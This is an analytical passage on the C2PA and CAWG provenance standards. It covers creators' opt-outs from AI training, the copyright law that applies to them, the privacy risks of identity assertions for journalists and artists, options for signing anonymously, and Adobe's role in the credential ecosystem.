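Neither organisation argues strongly for CAWG in particular. CEPIC mainly wants the older metadata recognised, and treats C2PA as a complement to it. The general argument for putting a signal in the file is still good, because an illustrator who posts on someone else's platform doesn't control its robots.txt. The Commission could meet that need with the older field, CAWG's assertion or both. The older field is simpler and somewhat more common, while CAWG's assertion distinguishes more uses and can show who signed it. If the Commission listed CAWG, creators would finally have a reason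 to use the assertion, which might be the only way to solve the circular problem with adoption.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general statute that makes an opt-out legally binding. Developers there rely on fair use, under which courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. An author's objection does not settle whether a use is fair. OpenAI published a piece called "Fair use benefits everyone" on the same day it promised to honour the new robots.txt signal, so it evidently does not see the promise as an admission that it needs permission.

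American creators may have a better claim against whoever removes the manifest. US law prohibits removing copyright management information, which includes an author's name and the terms for using a work, if the person removing it knows or should know that this will help or hide infringement. A manifest containing a photographer's name and her refusal to allow AI training could plausibly qualify as such information. She would have to prove that the remover knew or should have known this, which is difficult when software discards the metadata of every picture it resizes. If a court considers the training fair use, there may also be no infringement that the removal could have helped or hidden.

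According to Pinsent Masons, the UK government has shelved its proposal for a copyright exception with an opt-out after respondents objected to the burden on creators, and is gathering more evidence before it changes the law.

### Is silence consent?

In the EU, a developer relying on Article 4 can mine a lawfully accessible picture if nobody has reserved the rights. This copyright exception permits the use without the photographer's agreement, so the photographer's silence should not be read as consent. Similarly, a critic can quote a novel under the quotation exception without the novelist's consent.

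A missing preference is also poor evidence of what a creator wants. The photographer may not mind, or a platform may have removed her refusal, and the developer cannot tell which. Keller and Thomson sensibly record a missing preference as "unknown" and take no position on what a developer should assume.

One argument for letting developers use such works anyway is that asking permission for billions of pictures would be impractical, and many of the people who made them are impossible to trace. Creative Commons also worries that legal uncertainty about the exceptions already harms public-interest research. These are reasons to allow some mining without consent, but they don't entitle a developer to claim that the photographer agreed to it.

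## Does proving identity expose creators or make them dependent on Adobe?

A developer who wants explicit permission has to know who is giving it, so a photographer who wants to license a picture for training needs to attach a name that strangers can check. If she only wants to refuse, she can leave her name out, because a manifest can contain a training assertion without an identity assertion. The risks of proving identity therefore fall mostly on creators who want to grant permission or get credit for their work.

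### How does a creator prove who she is?

A news agency or record label can sign with its own certificate, which a certificate authority issues after checking the organisation's identity. Individuals rarely have one, so most would use an identity claims aggregator. In the Creator Assertions Working Group's 2024 draft, a photographer links her social media accounts to the aggregator or shows it an identity document. The aggregator checks these and stores the results. Each time she exports a signed picture, her software sends the aggregator a token that identifies her and the hashes of the statements she is vouching for. The aggregator puts her verified identities into a credential made for that one picture, signs it and sends it back.

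The aggregator gets a request for every picture she signs, though it does not need to receive the picture itself. It could use the hashes to recognise any published copy that still has its manifest, and so build a record of all her signed work and when she signed it.

The sample file in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* has an Adobe credential that lists four accounts: Instagram, LinkedIn, Twitter and Adobe's portfolio site, Behance. Each entry includes a username, a link and the time of the check. The username is "J Smith" on LinkedIn and "xyz" on the other three sites. Someone who knew this artist only as xyz could open the file and find a real name and a link to a professional profile.

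The artist could have avoided this by linking fewer accounts. CAWG's draft requires a name only if the aggregator has checked identity documents, and the name must then match those documents exactly. A username is enough for a social media account.

A pseudonym still links files to each other. If the same username is in every manifest, anyone can gather the artist's work from different websites and compare the dates and places recorded in the files. Most artists who sign their work would be happy for people to find the rest of it, but these links are dangerous for someone who publishes some work openly and needs to keep other work separate.

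### What have privacy and human rights groups found?

The most detailed outside review is World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, published in September 2025. Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon studied the specifications, followed public discussions among developers and interviewed people who had worked with the standard. These methods can show what the system permits, but not how often it has exposed anyone.

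They found that CAWG's identity assertion can link named people to particular files through commercial and government identity systems. CAWG uses a credential format whose documentation warns that others can track people by matching signatures and long-lived identifiers. Software can redact some assertions but not the record of edits, and the manifest shows that something has been redacted. When their research ended, CAWG's draft mentioned redacting a person's identity only in two illustrative examples.

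The World Privacy Forum describes CAWG's four uses as a way to give creators some control over training, but doesn't judge whether this amounts to consent. It also describes a prototype that reads a creator's digital wallet details from the metadata and pays her if she lets AI developers train on her images. But an artist who puts the same wallet address in every picture links them all, and if the payments are on a public blockchain, strangers could see those too.

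WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, wants provenance technology to succeed, but in July it published a report on these dangers, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The report presents seven adversarial scenarios, invented stories about how the technology could harm people, and groups the causes into regulatory misuse, "architectural capture" and implementation failures. About thirty experts reviewed it. The lead author, Jacobo Castellanos, co-chairs C2PA's own task force on threats and harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*.

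### A name attached by default

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length a scenario that involves CAWG directly. In it, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her international distributors require it. During setup she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software uses CAWG's identity assertion to attach her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced panel that she has never opened.

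Near the end of production, she films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. She sends the clip to a press freedom organisation abroad, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

The signature works as intended, and nobody has hacked anything. The software maker has ignored C2PA's user experience guidance, which calls for clear consent before a product starts collecting this kind of data. But the file is still valid, and C2PA can't stop a company from choosing a bad default.

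Redaction would help only partly. In one of CAWG's examples, a human rights organisation removes a videographer's identity before publishing her footage. But that organisation already knows who she is, whereas the filmmaker wanted to stay anonymous even to the recipient. Anyone who obtains the original file can also still read the videographer's name.

If she had posted the clip on social media, the platform would probably have stripped her name along with the rest of the manifest. Durable credentials would undo this accidental protection by recovering the lost manifest from an online store. The lookup that restores an artist's refusal to allow training can also restore her name, unless the store keeps the two separate.

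The obvious remedy is to leave identity off by default and ask creators at each export whether to include it. C2PA's existing conformance programme for products could perhaps test for this.

### Did C2PA leave identity out because of these dangers?

CCIA, the trade association that opposes EU recognition of CAWG's assertion, claims that C2PA left identity out of its standard because human rights groups warned that including it was dangerous.

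This is partly true. WITNESS worked within C2PA on harms, and its slides quote a guiding principle that the specifications must not require anyone making a claim to identify themselves. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* also lists, among its protections for journalists, a change in version 2.0 that bars explicit personal information from the assertions that C2PA controls.

Early versions of C2PA's specification had optional assertions for identified people. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA dropped them in January 2024 to separate how someone made a file from who made it, which fits C2PA's own account of its focus on machine identity. A rule against requiring identity does not explain the removal, because the assertions were optional. The warnings probably contributed, but CCIA overstates their role by treating them as the whole reason. If C2PA had thought identity too dangerous to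 include at all, it would hardly recommend another group's specification for it.

### Can a creator stay anonymous?

DIF rejects the worry about surveillance. It argues that C2PA alone allows "total anonymity" and that CAWG gives creators complete control over what they disclose.

CAWG's specification makes identity optional, but other people can take that choice away. The filmmaker's distributors insisted on the software, and a government could similarly force creators to give their names. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists, among possible abuses, laws that force journalists to identify themselves. WITNESS points out that a government could impose such a rule without changing the specification.

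A pseudonym hides an artist's name from readers if she links only accounts that don't reveal it, but the aggregator and the social network can still identify her, and a court or a hacker might get her name from either. CAWG is also developing "identity hooks", which would record that a creator was logged in when she made a file and let her decide later which identity to attach. Until she does, someone has to keep the link between the login and the file.

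An organisation can also sign in a person's place. In another of CAWG's examples, an advertising agency removes a designer's name and publishes the campaign under the sneaker brand's identity. A newspaper could protect a staff photographer in the same way. But a freelance illustrator has no employer to sign for her, and if a company signs a permission to train AI on her work, its signature does not show that she agreed.

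The signature on a file weakens the claim of total anonymity. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that even a file without a name has a claim signature, which the camera or software makes with a certificate. The authority that issued the certificate can always recognise it, and so can everyone else if the signer reuses it. Paquin, who brought a proposal to the Creator Assertions Working Group (2024) in its early months, had already warned in *C2PA Signer Privacy* that this could cancel out the privacy of an identity assertion.

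How much a reader can learn about an artist from a certificate depends on how many people share it. If a software company uses one certificate to sign for millions of customers, the reader learns little more than which program the artist used. But if her camera has its own certificate, the reader can tell that her pictures came from the same camera, even if none of them includes her name.

The tool a creator uses can also help identify them. In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights organisation signs some of its footage openly but leaves its name off footage of war crimes in a conflict zone. Both sets of footage carry the same tool's signature, and few other people in the region use that tool, so a government can work out who filmed the crimes.

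Paquin compares four ways to protect a signer:

| Approach | Can readers link her files? | Can the issuer trace her? | Does it fit the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse a certificate she made herself | Yes | No outside issuer | Yes |
| Get a new certificate for each file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use BBS signatures, which reveal only selected details | No | No | No |
| Hide the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

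Google uses the second approach on its Pixel 10 phone. The fourth approach lets a signer prove that she has a valid certificate from a trusted authority without showing which one. It only partly fits the standard, because ordinary software can make the original signature but current checking software can't process the anonymised version. Paquin has built prototypes of the last two, so the problem looks solvable, but artists can't rely on either yet.

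If an artist makes her own certificate, software that checks her file won't mark it as fully trusted, because the certificate does not come from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

A carefully chosen pseudonym is probably good enough for an illustrator who wants to hide her legal name from fans or her employer. Someone hiding from a government would be safer publishing without any credentials.

### Will unsigned work look suspect?

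That advice gets worse if people come to distrust files without credentials. Paquin imagines platforms favouring media with a verified origin, and compares this to the web's move from HTTP to the more secure HTTPS. Browsers now warn people about sites that still use HTTP. An election specialist who tested C2PA told the World Privacy Forum that warnings about content of "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust. In 2025, Castellanos predicted on WITNESS's blog that a significant portion of online content will always lack traceable provenance.

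Unsigned work is normal for now, and so few news photographs have C2PA data that nobody can sensibly distrust a picture for lacking it. Creators can also leave out their names without leaving out the whole manifest. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's open-source library, an identity from an unrecognised aggregator does not lower the rating of an otherwise trusted manifest.

But if most cameras and editing programs start signing files by default, people who remove credentials for their own safety and artists with old equipment will stand out.

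AI developers could decide to honour refusals only from people with verified identities, perhaps arguing that this prevents abuse. Artists would then have to identify themselves to opt out, even though proving identity is otherwise optional. Developers have little need for such a rule, since a false refusal deprives them of only one picture. They should accept anonymous refusals and ask for proof of identity only when they rely on a permission.

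### How much does Adobe control?

No prominent critic seems to have accused Adobe of dominating CAWG in particular. The closest is DIF's own comment that CAWG should consider competition and market structure so that media authenticity does not become "a perk in closed ecosystems". The concern about Adobe is therefore an inference from who writes the specifications, builds the software and runs the services.

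Adobe has had a large part in writing the specifications. Scouten, CAWG's co-chair, is an identity standards architect at Adobe and was drafting the group's documents from the start. In February 2024 the Creator Assertions Working Group (2024) decided to finish the part for certificates first, so that some business partners could proceed quickly. Credentials for people without certificates would come later because they needed more discussion. Organisations therefore had a finished way to sign before most individuals did.

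Since CAWG's move to DIF in 2025, Adobe has had less control over the process. Perry, the other co-chair, also administers C2PA's conformance programme, so he is independent of Adobe but not of C2PA. People from outside Adobe lead some task forces. Matthew Rappard of Cognitive Proof, for example, runs the one on user interfaces, according to DIF. Anyone who wants to take part has to join DIF first.

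The patent terms also limit Adobe's power, because a competitor could build its own product from the same specification. CAWG published its 2024 draft under the Community Specification License, in which contributors give others royalty-free use of any of their patents needed to implement the specification. Contributors can exclude particular patents by listing them, and the licence does not cover patents held by outsiders.

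Adobe's influence over the software is greater. The CAI's free tools are an obvious starting point for developers, and slides published by LF Decentralized Trust (2025) use Adobe's Inspect page to show what is in a manifest. Anyone can copy and change open-source code, so this alone does not tie creators to Adobe. But according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the tools can only check identity assertions that come from an aggregator, while they can both sign and check those that use an organisation's certificate. A company that wants to compete with Adobe as an aggregator has to write the signing part itself.

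The CAI's library trusts no aggregator by default, not even Adobe's, so anyone using it has to list the ones they accept. This is a sensible design, although companies will probably add a well-known aggregator like Adobe's long before they add a small competitor's. CAWG is working on a way for software to query trust registries, which might help new aggregators gain acceptance. In August 2026, its trust task force was discussing a test based on a photography contest.

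C2PA keeps a separate list of authorities whose certificates can sign manifests. The World Privacy Forum complained that, as of July 2025, the public knew very little about who managed this list or how they tested applicants. In October, C2PA (2025) partly answered this by stating that any certificate authority can join if it meets the published requirements, so Adobe does not decide alone who may sign.

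Creators are most likely to become dependent on Adobe through the aggregator service. Adobe is the only aggregator in the CAI's examples, and an artist who uses it needs Adobe's cooperation for every new signature. Old files depend on Adobe too, because the sample credential identifies its issuer by an Adobe web address, where checking software looks up the key. For attribution to last as Scouten hopes, Adobe would have to keep that address working for decades, or someone else would have to preserve the key.

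Adobe checks an artist's identity and learns which files she signs. It also sells generative AI, so it has a commercial interest in what AI developers may do with her work. This doesn't show that Adobe misuses the information, and Adobe does respect the refusals with its Firefly model. But an artist who distrusts AI companies could reasonably want a different aggregator.

She can avoid Adobe's service by signing for herself. In *CAWG Certificates*, the certificate authority SSL.com offers individuals a certificate for this at 49 dollars a year. She would also need software with a C2PA certificate to sign the rest of the manifest. But SSL.com checks her identity and puts the validated name in the file, so she would give up her pseudonym. To keep it without depending on Adobe, she would need another aggregator that accepts usernames, and AI developers would have to add that aggregator to their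 lists.
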